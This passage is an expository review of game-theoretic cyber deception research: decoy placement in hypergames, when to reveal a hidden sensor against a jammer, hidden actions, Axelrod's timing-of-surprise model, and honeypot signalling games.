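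*Deceptive Labeling* (Kulkarni, Luo and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example in which the opponent's error about the target guarantees the deceiver a win. The deceiver wants to reach state 5 of an eight-state game, but the opponent thinks the target is state 2. Without deception, the deceiver wins from states 5, 6 and 7. At state 4, the opponent could win by moving to state 3. The opponent expects to lose that way, because state 2 is one move further on, and goes to state 5 instead. The deceiver therefore also wins from state 4, even if the opponent chooses the rational move that helps the deceiver least. If the opponent gives every rational move some probability, the deceiver wins with probability one from every state that play can reach.

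Kulkarni and Fu also apply the method to a network of six hosts. The attacker has to compromise hosts 2 and 5 without touching a decoy, and doesn't know that host 4 is one. The defender can only suspend two non-critical services on host 3. The attacker expects to win from the starting state, but the algorithm finds a strategy that stops them. The defender wins from 131 states with equal information and from 193 with deception. These totals may not be directly comparable, because the hypergame's states also include how much progress the attacker mistakenly believes they have made, so one network position may appear several times.

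### Where should the decoys go?

To choose where to put decoys, a defender can run the method for each candidate placement and compare how many states become safe. Two decoys together can make more states safe than the sum of what each achieves alone, because each may block an exit that the other leaves open.

Two decoys can protect more positions together than the sum of what each protects alone. *Decoy Allocation Games on Graphs with Temporal Logic Objectives* (Kulkarni, Fu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in a network of 15 positions, with two decoys to place among four candidates, j, k, l and m. A single decoy at j, k, l or m protects 2, 4, 2 or 3 positions respectively. A simple method that adds up these separate figures picks k and m, for a total of 7. But k and l together protect 8, the most of any pair. The attacker has three ways out of a position called c, and a decoy at k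 covers two of them while a decoy at l covers the third, so the pair also protects c and one other position that neither decoy protects alone.

Their algorithm finds this pair by adding one decoy at a time and recomputing the protected region after each. This "greedy" method avoids testing every combination. If the decoys' effects combine in certain ways, it achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible result, but not every network meets this condition.

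In *Decoy Allocation Games*, every decoy is a trap that looks like an ordinary machine on the attacker's route. *Integrated Resource Allocation and Strategy Synthesis in Safety Games on Graphs* (Kulkarni, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) adds fake targets and tests both kinds of decoy in a grid where a cat protects two pieces of cheese from a mouse. The first trap works best next to real cheese, where it cuts off the mouse's final approach, while the first piece of fake cheese works best at the centre of the grid, where it diverts the mouse earlier.

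In the 2024 paper, Kulkarni and colleagues also consider an attacker who always takes the shortest guaranteed route to a target. Fake targets can then give complete protection even if the real ones are not disguised. In one example, an attacker two moves from a real target is one move from a fake, and so goes to the fake. They prove that, against this attacker, a fake target protects at least as many states as a trap in the same place. Against an attacker who picks at random among all moves that keep a win possible, fake targets and traps protect the same states, and never more than they would against the shortest-route attacker. Predictable attackers are easier to mislead, so a defender who assumes the attacker will take the shortest route may overestimate the protection.

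Kulkarni and colleagues score a decoy placement by the share of the attacker's winning states that it makes safe. In the grid, one trap makes 28 per cent of these states safe, and two make 50 per cent safe. They call this share the "value of deception", but they measure it against a network with no decoys, so it includes states where the decoy would have helped even if the attacker had known about it, for example by taking away a route.

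Exploits often fail in practice, but these models do not account for that. Ma, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Decoy Resource Allocation for Proactive Defense in Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, give each attack step a chance of failing and let the defender choose how valuable each decoy looks. In a simulated attack graph with two decoys, making them attractive cut the attacker's chance of reaching the real target from 60.33 to 8.63 per cent. The decoys' positions also affected the result. On a 6×6 grid, the attacker succeeded 9.9 per cent of the time with one pair of positions and 3.99 per cent with another. With the second pair, making a few attack steps look more costly reduced the figure to 0.286 per cent. These large effects were measured against a simulated attacker who cannot tell decoys from targets and always pursues the highest apparent reward.

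### How the computation grows

A single game is not hard to solve for its size. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of states and moves for a guarantee against every rational choice, and roughly with the square of that number for a guarantee with probability one.

Planning is difficult because there are so many states. Suppose the defender can switch one service on or off on each of n hosts. The intruder can be on any of the n hosts, there are 2ⁿ combinations of services, and it can be either side's turn, which gives 2n·2ⁿ states. That is 320 states for 5 hosts, about 42 million for 20 and about 10¹⁷ for 50. Including passwords, privileges and the attacker's checklist multiplies the number further.

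Choosing where to put the decoys adds to the computation. Five decoys can be placed among 50 candidate positions in about 2.1 million ways. The greedy method solves only 240 games, but it can miss the best placement. In one of Kulkarni and colleagues' random 150-state games, starting with the best single fake target led to a pair that protected 79.2 per cent of the attacker's winning states, while another pair protected 80.6 per cent. Small grids can also require a lot of computation. The grid with the cat and mouse had only 49 cells but needed 4,050 states, and placing two decoys meant solving 85 hypergames. The method of Ma and colleagues took 22.5 seconds on a 6×6 grid and 186 seconds on a 10×10 grid, about eight times as long for fewer than three times as many cells.

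A defender can model a large company network as a set of small games, one for each part of the network, where the outcome of one game determines which comes next (Zhu, 2026, *Game Petri Nets*). For a network of 39 segments, Zhu reports that this model needs about 10⁴ nodes, compared with roughly 10²⁵ for a single game tree. The saving depends on only one small game being active at a time, so the model fits a lone intruder better than a team working in several places at once.

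### What the guarantee rests on

"With probability one" means certain within the model, and the result applies to a real network only if several conditions hold.

The attack graph has to be correct. If the backup server in the five-host example also held a copy of the customer data, an intruder who reached host 3 would have what they wanted, and none of the five "safe" states would be safe.

The attacker also has to act rationally within the false game, and the defender has to know what that game is. Real intruders are often curious, and if one in ten of those who reach the backup server opens the "print server" first, that tenth gets the real data. Zhu distinguishes incentives from guards. Deception makes an attack less rewarding, but only a guard, such as a rule that blocks a connection, can make the target unreachable. In the five-host network, blocking every connection from hosts 2 and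 3 to host 5 would protect the database whatever the intruder believed. When a company can do that without disrupting its work, hardening is a better choice than deception.

The models treat a decoy as the end of the attack, so the decoy has to stay convincing and someone has to act on the alarm. If the intruder recognises host 4 as a fake and returns to the backup server, they know enough to win from every state. In *Deceptive Labeling*, Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that if contact with a decoy would reveal the deception, the defender may need to keep the attacker away from it rather than lure them to it.

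Finally, Kulkarni and Fu assume that both sides observe everything that happens. The defender knows where the intruder is before any decoy raises an alarm, so the method suits a company managing an intrusion it has already detected. The attacker knows every connection in the network and sees every change to the firewall. Most intruders know much less, and they may not know which of their own moves the defender can see.

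## When should a defender reveal a sensor the attacker does not know about?

In the decoy models, the defender sees everything that happens. Many real defenders see only what their sensors report, and an attacker who can jam those sensors can leave them uncertain about what is happening. A sensor the attacker doesn't know about is safe from jamming until the defender first uses it. Using it reveals it and lets the attacker start preparing to jam it, so the defender has to choose carefully when to do so.

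Udupa, Hemida, Kamhoua and Fu (2024) turned this choice into a problem a computer can solve. Their sensor-revealing game is a level-2 hypergame in which the defender knows about every sensor and knows which ones are missing from the attacker's perceptual game. The news page of Jie Fu's laboratory at the University of Florida listed no journal or conference version of the work up to October 2025.

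Here, unlike in a network intrusion, the defender steers a system towards a target and the attacker tries to stop it from getting there. *Synthesizing Attack-Aware Control and Active Sensing Strategies under Reactive Sensor Attacks* (Udupa, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a drone that has to reach a flag before its battery runs out. A randomly drifting cloud can block its way, and the drone depends on a network of sensors to locate the cloud. An attacker who jams those sensors can make the mission fail without touching the drone.

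### Beliefs as sets of possible states

Each turn of the game has four steps:

1. The defender chooses a control action, such as "move right", and a few sensors to query.
2. The system moves to a new state. The action limits which states are possible, and chance picks one of them.
3. The attacker sees the new state and everything the defender chose, and then jams some of the sensors.
4. The defender receives readings from the queried sensors that the attacker did not jam.

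Every sensor covers certain states and answers one question, which is whether the system is now in any of them. The defender combines the answers into a belief, B, which is the set of states the system might be in. To update it, the defender first replaces B with B′, the set of all states that the chosen action could have led to from any state in B. The defender then removes the states that contradict the readings:

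B″ = B′ ∩ O

where O is the set of states consistent with the readings. Suppose a drone might be in cell 2 or cell 3 and moves one cell to the right, but sometimes fails to move. It could now be in cell 2, 3 or 4. If a sensor that covers cells 3 and 4 answers "yes", the new belief is {3, 4}. If the attacker jams that sensor, the belief remains {2, 3, 4}.

A belief of this kind contains no probabilities, because the defender wants to reach the target with probability one. To do that, the defender needs to know which states are possible, but not how likely each one is.

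Jamming can leave too many states in the defender's belief, but Udupa and colleagues proved in 2022 that the true state always stays there, because a missing reading removes nothing. The proof assumes that the attacker can only block readings. If the attacker could forge a "no", the defender might rule out the true state. The defender must also know which sensors are jammed, which is reasonable because no reading arrives from them.

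A belief-based strategy chooses the same action whenever the defender has the same belief, since the defender cannot tell the possible states apart. An action is therefore safe only if it is safe in every state the defender considers possible. Even if the defender could easily win from either of two states, being unable to tell them apart is dangerous when the action that wins from one loses from the other.

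The 2022 algorithm finds the beliefs from which success is certain by first discarding every position where the attacker could defeat even a defender with perfect sight. It then applies the same kind of repeated elimination as the decoy method, keeping only positions where the defender can stay within the set and always has some chance of progress. The chance of failure shrinks to zero over time. If each attempt succeeds with a probability of at least p, the chance of failing k times in a row is at most (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.1, that is about 0.5 per cent after 50 attempts.

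All this assumes the defender knows that someone is jamming the sensors. *Qualitative Planning in Imperfect Information Games with Active Sensing* (Kulkarni, Han and colleagues, 2021) studies a defender who mistakes jamming for random equipment failure. If failures are random, a defender who keeps querying a sensor will eventually get a reading, but a jammer can block that reading every time. The paper's algorithm looks for positions where the attacker can exploit this mistake to keep the defender from the target with certainty, even though the defender believes that success is certain.

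### A clock that starts with the first query

The reaction delay, τ, is the time between when the attacker discovers the hidden sensor and when they can first jam it. The attacker might need that time to locate the sensor or find its frequency.

The model tracks this with a counter that stays at −1 while the sensor is secret. The first query sets the counter to 0, and it then rises by one each turn until it reaches τ. From then on, the attacker can jam the hidden sensor like any other. The delay τ is therefore the number of turns, counting from the first query, in which the sensor is certain to work. If τ = 2, the defender gets two protected readings, but if τ = 0, the attacker can jam the sensor immediately and the defender gets none.

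The protected period keeps running whether or not the defender queries the sensor again, so the defender cannot save protected readings for later. A defender who expects to need two of them should make the first query when both needs are close together in time.

### Two stages, with the second solved first

The defender first solves the attacker's perceptual game, which leaves out the hidden sensor. The solution sorts positions into those where the defender is certain to succeed, those where the attacker is certain to stop the defender, and those in between. The in-between positions, called open positions here, are positive winning for the defender, who might reach the target but cannot guarantee it.

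The rest of the interaction has two stages. The *initial game* lasts until the defender queries the hidden sensor, and the *delay-attack game* follows. In the delay-attack game, the attacker knows about the sensor and plays as well as possible, but cannot jam it until the counter reaches τ.

Whether a query helps the defender depends on what follows it, so the algorithm uses backward induction, solving the last stage first. It finds every position in the delay-attack game from which the defender can still guarantee success. These positions become an additional goal in the initial game, where a query counts as a win if it leads to one of them and as a failure otherwise.

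Until the defender queries the hidden sensor, both sides choose only actions that are subjectively rationalizable in the attacker's perceptual game, which is the game as the attacker understands it. The query is the only other action available to the defender.

The solutions combine into a rule for when to query:

- If the known sensors are enough to guarantee success, the defender uses them and keeps the hidden sensor secret.
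- In an open position that the initial game shows to be winnable, the defender follows that game's strategy. It calls for the query only when success will still be certain afterwards, wherever chance takes the system and whatever the attacker then jams.
- Once the sensor is no longer secret, the defender follows the strategy from the delay-attack game.

Udupa, Hemida, Kamhoua and Fu proved that this procedure finds every position from which the defender can guarantee success against an attacker who acts rationally on what they know. For any other position, the rule does not specify what to do, even if using the sensor would improve the defender's odds.

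In one respect, this guarantee is stronger than the one for decoys, which a curious intruder could break by opening the "wrong" server. In the initial game, a jamming choice is irrational only if it gives the defender a certain win, so an irrational attacker helps the defender. The plan depends on the attacker's ignorance and delay, but it doesn't require the attacker to be rational.

### A five-state example

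Udupa, Hemida, Kamhoua and Fu illustrate the method with a five-state system. It starts in s1, the target is s5, and s4 is a dead end. The defender has two actions, a and b. From s1, either action leads at random to s2 or s3. At s2, action b reaches the target and a leads to the dead end. At s3, the effects of the two actions are reversed.

The defender can query two of four sensors each turn, and the attacker can jam one. The attacker does not know about sensor B. The table shows how each sensor would answer in the two states the defender needs to tell apart.

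| Sensor | Answer at s2 | Answer at s3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes |
| B (hidden) | No | Yes |
| C | No | No |
| D | Yes | Yes |

Sensors A, C and D return the same reading in s2 and s3, so without B, the defender leaves s1 with the belief {s2, s3}, even if the attacker jams nothing. Neither action is safe in both states, so the defender has to guess, which makes s1 an open position. If s2 and s3 are equally likely, the guess is right half the time.

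Installing B does not help if the attacker knows about it and is ready to jam it, because the defender must then go back to guessing between s2 and s3.

Now suppose B is hidden and the reaction delay is 1. The defender queries A and B while leaving s1. The attacker sees the query and learns that B exists, but can jam only A this turn. If B returns "yes", the system is in s3 and the defender chooses a. If B returns "no", it is in s2 and the defender chooses b. In each case the chosen action leads to the target, so this one query makes the defender's win certain rather than merely possible.

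The defender has to query B with the move out of s1, because a reading arrives after the move it accompanies. A defender who leaves s1 without querying B must choose between a and b before B can return a useful reading.

Querying too early is just as bad. The example can be extended with an earlier state, s0, from which both actions lead to s1. A defender who queries B on the way to s1 learns only that the system is not in s3, which they already knew. The counter then reaches 1 on the next move, when the defender needs B, and the attacker jams it. With a delay of 2, the early query would have done no harm.

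The addition also separates the value of the secret from the value of the delay. In the original example, the delay alone protects the reading, because an attacker who learned about B at s1 but still needed a turn to prepare could not have stopped it. If the game starts at s0, secrecy matters too, because it lets the defender decide when the attacker starts preparing. An attacker who knows about B from the beginning is ready in time, while one who learns about it on the move out of s1 is not.

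### Why the defender should act normally until the query

As with decoys, an irrational move by the defender would alert the attacker, even if the move did not involve the hidden sensor. In the model, the defender cannot profit from confusing the attacker in this way.

In an open position, the attacker regards a defender's action as rational if it leaves the defender any chance of success. An action is irrational only if it is sure to lead to a position where the attacker can prevent the defender from ever succeeding. Such an action surprises the attacker, but the surprise doesn't help the defender because the action has already lost the game.

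The hidden sensor cannot help the defender win from those positions either. The attacker's task there is to keep the system away from the target for ever, and to be certain of success the attacker must have a response to everything the defender could do. Those responses still work against a defender with perfect sight, who has the same actions available and only chooses among them with better information. A hidden sensor can give the defender perfect sight at most, so it cannot change the outcome.

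A hidden sensor can therefore make the defender's success certain only from open positions, where the known sensors do not already guarantee success and the attacker is not certain to win.

This standard of normal behaviour is lenient, because a defender could take a strange detour every day and still count as rational if the target remained within reach. An attacker who keeps records of the defender's habits might become suspicious much sooner than in the model.

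### Results on a graph and a grid

To summarise how much the hidden sensor helps, the researchers define a value of deception for the whole game:

VoD = (|PWin₁(G²)| − |PWin₁(G⁰)|) / |PWin₁(G²)|

PWin₁(G²) is the set of open positions in the attacker's perceptual game, and PWin₁(G⁰) is the set that remain open when the defender can also use the hidden sensor. Vertical bars around a set mean the number of positions in it. The value is the share of open positions that the hidden sensor turns into certain wins.

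They also define a value for each position, which is 1 if success becomes certain and the strategy uses the hidden sensor there immediately, and 0 otherwise. A position where the defender should make an ordinary move first and query the sensor later therefore has a value of 0, although it still counts towards the value for the whole game.

The first case study is a graph of 25 nodes. The defender has to reach node 11 or 12 and avoid nodes 3, 9 and 16. The defender can query three of the five sensors per turn, and the attacker can jam one. Sensor B is hidden from the attacker.

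The second is a 6×6 grid modelled on the video game *Mario Bros.* Mario tries to reach the Princess without running into bombs or a Piranha Plant, while King Koopa jams his sensors. Mario's moves are unreliable, so when he tries to go up he may slip to a neighbouring cell. Two of the four sensors are hidden, and using either one reveals both.

| Reaction delay | Graph: starting nodes with certain success | Graph: value of deception | Grid: starting cells with certain success | Grid: value of deception | Grid: solving time (seconds) |
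|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 421 |
| 1 | 12 | 0.25 | 8 | 0.105 | 479 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.25 | 12 | 0.315 | 805 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.50 | 14 | 0.421 | 1,192 |

On the graph, three extra nodes give a value of 0.25, which implies that 12 nodes were open initially. Another nine are already certain wins. The remaining four are consistent with the three nodes the defender has to avoid and node 17, where the attacker wins whether or not the defender has a hidden sensor. The same arithmetic gives 19 open cells on the grid.

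A secret sensor gives the defender no advantage in either case study if the attacker can jam it as soon as the defender uses it (the zeros in the first row). When the researchers ran both cases with an attacker who knew about every sensor from the start, the defender was certain of success from the same nine nodes and six cells. Adding sensors without hiding them therefore gained the defender nothing by this measure. The improvements in the later rows come from combining secrecy with delay.

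Node 5 works like s1 in the small example. One action from it leads to node 4 or node 10, and the defender has no action that is safe in both. Of the five sensors, only B covers exactly one of these nodes. A delay of 1 is enough.

The grid shows why a longer delay can help. From cell 15, Mario can move right and end up in cell 10 or cell 16, which require different next moves. One protected reading of a hidden sensor shows which cell he is in. From cell 21, he may need a protected reading to find out where he has landed and, if it is cell 15, another for the next move. King Koopa can jam the second reading if the delay is 1 but not if it is 2, so with a delay of 2 Mario is certain to win from cell 21.

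Some increases in delay help more than others. On the graph, raising the delay from 1 to 2 adds no nodes, while raising it from 2 to 3 adds three. The benefit depends on how many times in quick succession the defender has to tell similar-looking states apart.

The measure gives every open position equal weight, regardless of how often the defender would be in it. Only reaching certainty counts, so raising the chance of success from 99 to 100 per cent counts as much as raising it from 10 to 100 per cent, and raising it from 10 to 99 per cent counts for nothing. So a value of 0.50 doesn't mean that the defender succeeds 50 per cent more often.

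Both case studies are computer simulations of jamming in which an algorithm computed the attacker's moves. They do not measure the time, effort or money an intruder spends on a network intrusion. Of the four effects that defensive deception can have, they come closest to prevention, since the attacker cannot stop the defender from reaching the target. They include no deadline, so they cannot show how long anything would take.

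The nearest equivalent on a company network might be a secret monitoring program that an intruder would disable if they knew about it. Blocking the intruder based on what the program recorded could reveal the program. By analogy, the security team should wait to block the intruder until it can finish removing them before they disable the program. This seems sensible, but these simulations do not test it.

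Solving time limits the method to small problems. Solving the graph took between 1.1 and 3.1 seconds on a desktop computer, depending on the delay, and the grid took roughly 370 to 420 times as long. A system with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 possible beliefs, which is about 34 million for 25 states and 69 billion for 36. Only some of these arise in play, but Udupa and colleagues showed in 2022 that the underlying problem is EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm's solving time grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case.

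### Hidden actions can do more than hidden sensors

Kulkarni and Fu's earlier *Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies in Reachability Games with Action Misperception* addresses the same question for a secret action instead of a secret sensor. Both players see everything, but one has actions that the opponent doesn't know about. The opponent learns about them by seeing them used.

Their smallest example has four states. The deceiver wants to reach s0 and can do so only from s1, using a secret action. At s2, the opponent sends the game either to s1 or to s3, which leads back to s2. If the opponent knew about the secret action, they would always choose s3 and the deceiver would never win. Without that knowledge, they think both choices are safe. If they pick at random, they will choose s1 sooner or later, and the deceiver wins on the next move. But if the deceiver uses the secret action at s3, where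 it achieves nothing, the opponent learns about it and never chooses s1 again.

Kulkarni and Fu then tested a robot on a 4×4 grid. It had to visit two flags, and its adversary did not know that it could make three kinds of diagonal move. Against an adversary that knew about these moves, the robot was certain to win from 934 positions. When the robot exploited the adversary's ignorance, that number rose by about 25 per cent, to 1,172.

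All 238 additional positions were lost against an informed adversary. A hidden action can make such positions winnable because it changes what the deceiver can do, whereas a hidden sensor changes only what the defender knows. However, Kulkarni and Fu's result holds only if the opponent gives every safe-looking action some probability. If the opponent in the four-state example always chose s3, the secret action would never help.

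Shi, Han and Fu (2023), in *Quantitative Planning with Action Deception in Concurrent Stochastic Games*, used a simple soccer game on a 3×5 grid to study how much a hidden action improves a player's odds when success cannot be guaranteed. Both players move at the same time, and one has a secret move that takes them two cells down in a single turn. This player starts with the strategy the opponent expects, then switches once to the best strategy for the true game. The secret move may come some time after the switch.

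That gap matters because the opponent might notice the change of strategy first. Shi and colleagues model this with a running score. After each turn, the opponent compares how likely the latest events would be with and without a switch, adds the natural logarithm of the ratio to the score, and resets any negative score to zero. The opponent concludes that the strategy has changed when the score reaches a threshold of 2. If each turn's events are twice as likely under the new strategy, each turn adds about 0.69, so the opponent notices after three turns.

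An opponent who has noticed the change but has not yet worked out the secret move is hard to predict. Shi and colleagues therefore plan for the worst case, in which the opponent immediately plays the best reply in the true game. They prove that this plan gives a lower bound on what the deceiver can gain.

They define the value of deception as the deceiver's worst-case payoff with the switching strategy minus the payoff against an opponent who knew about the secret move all along. On a scale of 0 to 100, this value ranged from 0 to 72.3, depending on where the players started. Exploiting the opponent's delay in noticing gained the deceiver up to 46.6 points over a plan that assumes the opponent notices at once. In the cases they tried, misjudging the opponent's threshold reduced the deceiver's payoff by at most 3.5 points.

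This measure shows the size of the gain, which the share of open positions cannot, and compares the deceived opponent directly with an informed one. However, the two approaches model different delays. In the soccer game, the opponent is slow to notice the deception, and the worst-case plan assumes they respond as soon as they do. In the sensor-revealing game, the attacker notices the first query immediately but needs time to develop a response. A real attacker may well be slow at both, in which case either model would underestimate how long the defender has.

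*Sensor-Reveal Games*, by Hespanha and Garagić, models an attacker who decides whether to do something illegal and also controls which sensor's measurements reach the defender. The defender has no secret sensor to reveal, so the paper deals with a different problem from the one its title suggests.

### What if the attacker knows less, or suspects more?

The attacker in the sensor-revealing game sees the system's true state and every action and query before deciding what to jam. Few real attackers know this much, but the assumption is cautious because a plan that succeeds against this attacker also succeeds against one who sees less, as long as the hidden sensor stays secret and the delay is no shorter.

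The assumption about suspicion is much less cautious. The attacker never considers that there might be a hidden sensor until the defender uses it. In *When to Deceive* (2025), by contrast, the attacker doesn't know which deception technique is active, if any, but assigns a probability to each possibility at every stage. An attacker who thinks like this might prepare for a sensor they have never seen, for example by bringing equipment that can jam a wide range of frequencies. The reaction delay could then fall to zero, and with no delay, hiding the sensor gained nothing in either simulation.

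The defender also has to know the delay. The plan still works if the attacker takes longer than expected, because the attacker has fewer options for longer, but the guarantee of success may disappear if the attacker is faster. For example, a defender who starts from node 0 on the 25-node graph is certain to succeed if the delay is 3 but not if it is 2. It is safer to plan with the shortest plausible delay, although fewer positions will then look like certain wins.

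## When is surprise worth using, and what remains once the attacker expects deception?

The sensor-revealing game ends when the defender reaches the target, so it leaves out the disadvantage of having no secret left afterwards. A company faces many intrusions, and some matter far more than others. If it uses a secret monitoring program to remove an intruder from a test server, later intruders may know to disable the program before they attack the payroll system.

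### Saving a secret for higher stakes

Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, examined this problem for governments. A double agent or a cracked code can surprise an opponent, but using it risks revealing it, so its owner has to decide which events are important enough to justify the risk. The German air raid on Coventry in 1940 is a disputed example. One author Axelrod cites believed that Britain deliberately ignored what it had learned from decoded messages, to keep its codebreaking secret, but two others rejected the story.

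Axelrod illustrates the choice with a die. The player can cash in a roll or pay to wait for a better one. Cashing in the first roll earns $7 on average, waiting for a 3 or more earns $8.25, and waiting for a 6 loses $3. (A prize of $3 per spot and a charge of $3.50 per roll would produce these figures.) Waiting for a 3 or more is the best policy because holding out for a higher roll adds more to the charges than to the prize.

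Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to computer attacks. Their "resource" is a means of exploiting a weakness in a target's system, which the target may repair at any time and is more likely to repair after an attack. The model uses four quantities:

- The stakes, s, are what the owner would gain by using the resource now. The owner knows today's stakes, but knows only how likely each level of stakes is in future.
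- Stealth, S, is the probability that the resource will still work next period if the owner uses it now.
- Persistence, P, is the probability that it will still work next period if the owner does not use it now.
- The discount factor, w, is what a gain of 1 next period is worth today.

The owner chooses a threshold, T, and uses the resource whenever the stakes are at least T. Let r be the probability that this happens in a given period, and G the average stakes when it does. The value of owning the resource, V, is then

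V = r(G + wSV) + (1 − r)wPV

The first term covers periods when the owner uses the resource, gains G and may still have it afterwards. The second covers periods when the owner waits. Solving for V gives

V = rG / [1 − wP + rw(P − S)]

The rule for using the resource follows from comparing the two choices. Using it today brings s + wSV, and waiting brings wPV, so the owner should use it when

s ≥ w(P − S)V

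The right-hand side is the expected loss from using the resource, which is its discounted future value multiplied by the extra risk of losing it. If using it adds no risk, the expected loss is zero and there is no reason to wait.

Suppose the stakes in each round are the roll of a die, w is 0.9, and the resource is always lost once used, so S = 0. The table gives V for each threshold.

| Use the resource at stakes of | Value if P = 0.9 | Value if P = 1 |
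|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 2 or more | 3.85 | 3.92 |
| 3 or more | 4.11 | 4.29 |
| 4 or more | **4.20** | 4.55 |
| 5 or more | 3.99 | **4.58** |
| 6 | 3.08 | 4.00 |

If an unused resource survives each round with probability 0.9, the owner should use it when the stakes are 4 or more, because keeping it is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 4.20, or about 3.4. Under this policy, the resource has a 1 in 11 chance of becoming useless before the owner uses it. If an unused resource always survives, keeping it is worth 0.9 × 4.58, or about 4.1, and the owner should wait for stakes of at least 5.

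Small errors make little difference here. With P = 0.9, acting on a 3 loses about 2 per cent of the value, but holding out for a 6 loses more than a quarter.

Rare but very high stakes justify more patience. Axelrod and Iliev suggest replacing the six stakes in their example with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With these stakes, the best policy is to wait for one of the top two if P = 0.9, and for the highest if P = 1.

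All but one of Axelrod and Iliev's case studies fit their rule. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, relied on four unknown software flaws, any of which someone might have fixed, so it probably had low persistence. It was also stealthy, escaping detection for 17 months. Low persistence and high stealth both favour early use. The exception is China's halt of rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, during a dispute over a detained trawler captain. China's hold on the market could have lasted for years, but using it prompted other countries to invest in their own production. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have waited for higher stakes. They estimated stealth and persistence after the events, so the cases illustrate the model without testing it.

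### Timing a defender's surprise

Axelrod and Iliev wrote their model for an attacker and suggested that defenders use it to estimate how high the stakes must be before an attacker strikes. Applying it to a defender's own hidden capability extends the model and requires some care.

"Using" a hidden sensor has to mean doing something the attacker can notice. A monitoring program's stealth is close to 1 while it only records an intruder, and lower if the defender acts on its records. Stealth is also higher when the attacker takes a long time to react to discovering the sensor, because it keeps working in the meantime.

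Persistence is hard to estimate. For attackers, Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that other people independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent of browser flaws within three years, but they give no such figure for defenders' secrets. A monitoring product that anyone can buy and take apart presumably has lower persistence than one a company built for itself.

Axelrod also notes that if the risk of losing a secret is constant per year, a longer gap between incidents strengthens the case for using the secret on a minor one. In the die example, a company with one serious incident a year should wait for a 4 or higher. If incidents come three years apart, a secret with a 10 per cent chance of leaking each year has only about a 73 per cent chance of surviving from one to the next. With three years of discounting as well, the best threshold falls to 2.

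The extension's weakest point is Axelrod's assumption that the stakes do not depend on whether the owner will use the resource. But an attacker chooses what to attack, and could begin with something of moderate value to make the defender reveal hidden defences before attacking the real target. A defender whose threshold for using those defences is fixed and predictable would encourage this.

### What the attacker learns from watching

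In these timing models, an opponent either discovers a secret or doesn't, but attackers also learn gradually by observing the defender's actions. Gharesifard and Cortés (2010), in *Evolution of the perception about the opponent in hypergames*, studied a simple method called swap learning. Each player ranks the possible outcomes in the order they think the opponent prefers. If the opponent moves from outcome x to outcome y, and the player had ranked x above y, the player swaps the two.

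Suppose an intruder is using a stolen account and believes that the company would prefer to leave it alone, then to disable it, and lastly to slow it down. The company's actual order is "slow down", "leave alone", "disable". When the account slows down, the intruder swaps "slow down" with "leave alone", so the believed order becomes "slow down", "disable", "leave alone". The intruder now has one of the three pairs of options in the wrong order instead of two. But the remaining error is new, because the intruder used to know that the company would rather leave the account alone than disable it.

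Gharesifard and Cortés proved that swap learning always reduces misperception, which they measured as the mismatch between perceived and true preferences. But swap learning can leave the player with an inconsistent view of which outcomes are stable. They proposed a modified method that avoids this, but it is guaranteed to reduce misperception only in some hypergames.

Players can also stop learning before they discover the truth. *Hypergame Theory for Decentralized Resource Allocation in Multi-user Semantic Communications* (2024), which applies swap learning to wireless networks, notes that players may settle into an equilibrium without exploring some possible outcomes.

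The attacker's remaining errors do not necessarily help the defender. *Adaptation Procedure in misinformation games* (2025) models players who revise their view of the game when they receive an unexpected payoff. In the earlier example with two servers, the attacker believes that the decoy, A, is worth 10 if unguarded and 0 if guarded. The attacker tries A while the defender is guarding B, and loses 2. If the attacker corrects only that figure, they now expect −2 from A and 0 from B when B is guarded, and 0 from A and 4 from B when A is guarded. B is better in both cases, so the attacker never returns to A and never learns that attacking it when guarded also loses 2, but this remaining error no longer benefits the defender.

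### Teaching the attacker a false lesson

A defender who knows how an attacker learns can exploit that learning. In *Stealthy strategies for deception in hypergames with asymmetric information* (2011), Gharesifard and Cortés consider a deceiver who wants to stop an opponent, called the mark, from making a particular move. The mark uses swap learning and assumes that the deceiver's every action reflects its real preferences.

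Suppose the mark expects to gain by moving from outcome x to outcome y. The deceiver could respond by choosing another outcome, u, which the mark likes less than x, but the mark doesn't expect this. The deception works as follows:

1. The deceiver identifies an outcome, w, that involves the same action by the mark as y does, and that the mark thinks the deceiver likes at least as much as y. This can be y itself.
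2. The deceiver steers the game to w, making only moves that the mark expects.
3. At w, the deceiver chooses u. The mark swaps w and u in their list, and so concludes that the deceiver would prefer u to y.
4. The mark now expects the deceiver to answer the move to y with u, and no longer makes it.

For example, a company might shut down its sales database the first time an intruder touches it, even though it could not withstand a second shutdown. The intruder concludes that the company would do this every time, and so leaves the database alone. A false belief about the company's priorities would have deterred the intruder, without any fake machine.

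The deceiver cannot always reach a suitable w, because the mark's moves also affect the course of the game. In an example with 50 outcomes, the deceiver's best plan had an estimated 52 per cent chance of reaching one along the intended path. If the mark departs from that path, the algorithm looks for another. The method also requires that the mark never suspect a bluff. An attacker who suspects one might see the shutdown and infer nothing from it.

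### Honeypots against an attacker who expects them

In a signalling game, a sender with private information sends a message, and a receiver who knows that the message may be false decides how to respond. *A game theoretic investigation of deception in network security* (Carroll and Grosu, 2011) uses such a game to model a defender who can disguise honeypots as normal systems and vice versa. *Deception by Design* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2015) adapts that model. The attacker knows what share of the machines are honeypots, but not which ones. The defender labels each machine "normal" or "honeypot", truthfully or not, and the attacker then attacks it or withdraws.

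Honest labelling is not an equilibrium, because an attacker who trusted the labels would attack the normal machines and avoid the honeypots, and the defender would then do better by swapping the labels. In the equilibria without randomisation, the defender therefore gives every machine the same label and the attacker ignores it. The false label's only benefit to the defender is that it doesn't reveal which machines are honeypots.

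Whether the attacker attacks depends on the share of honeypots, h. In Pawlick and Zhu's numerical example, an attacker gains 15 by attacking a normal machine, loses 22 by attacking a honeypot and gets 0 by withdrawing. The average payoff from attacking is

15(1 − h) − 22h = 15 − 37h

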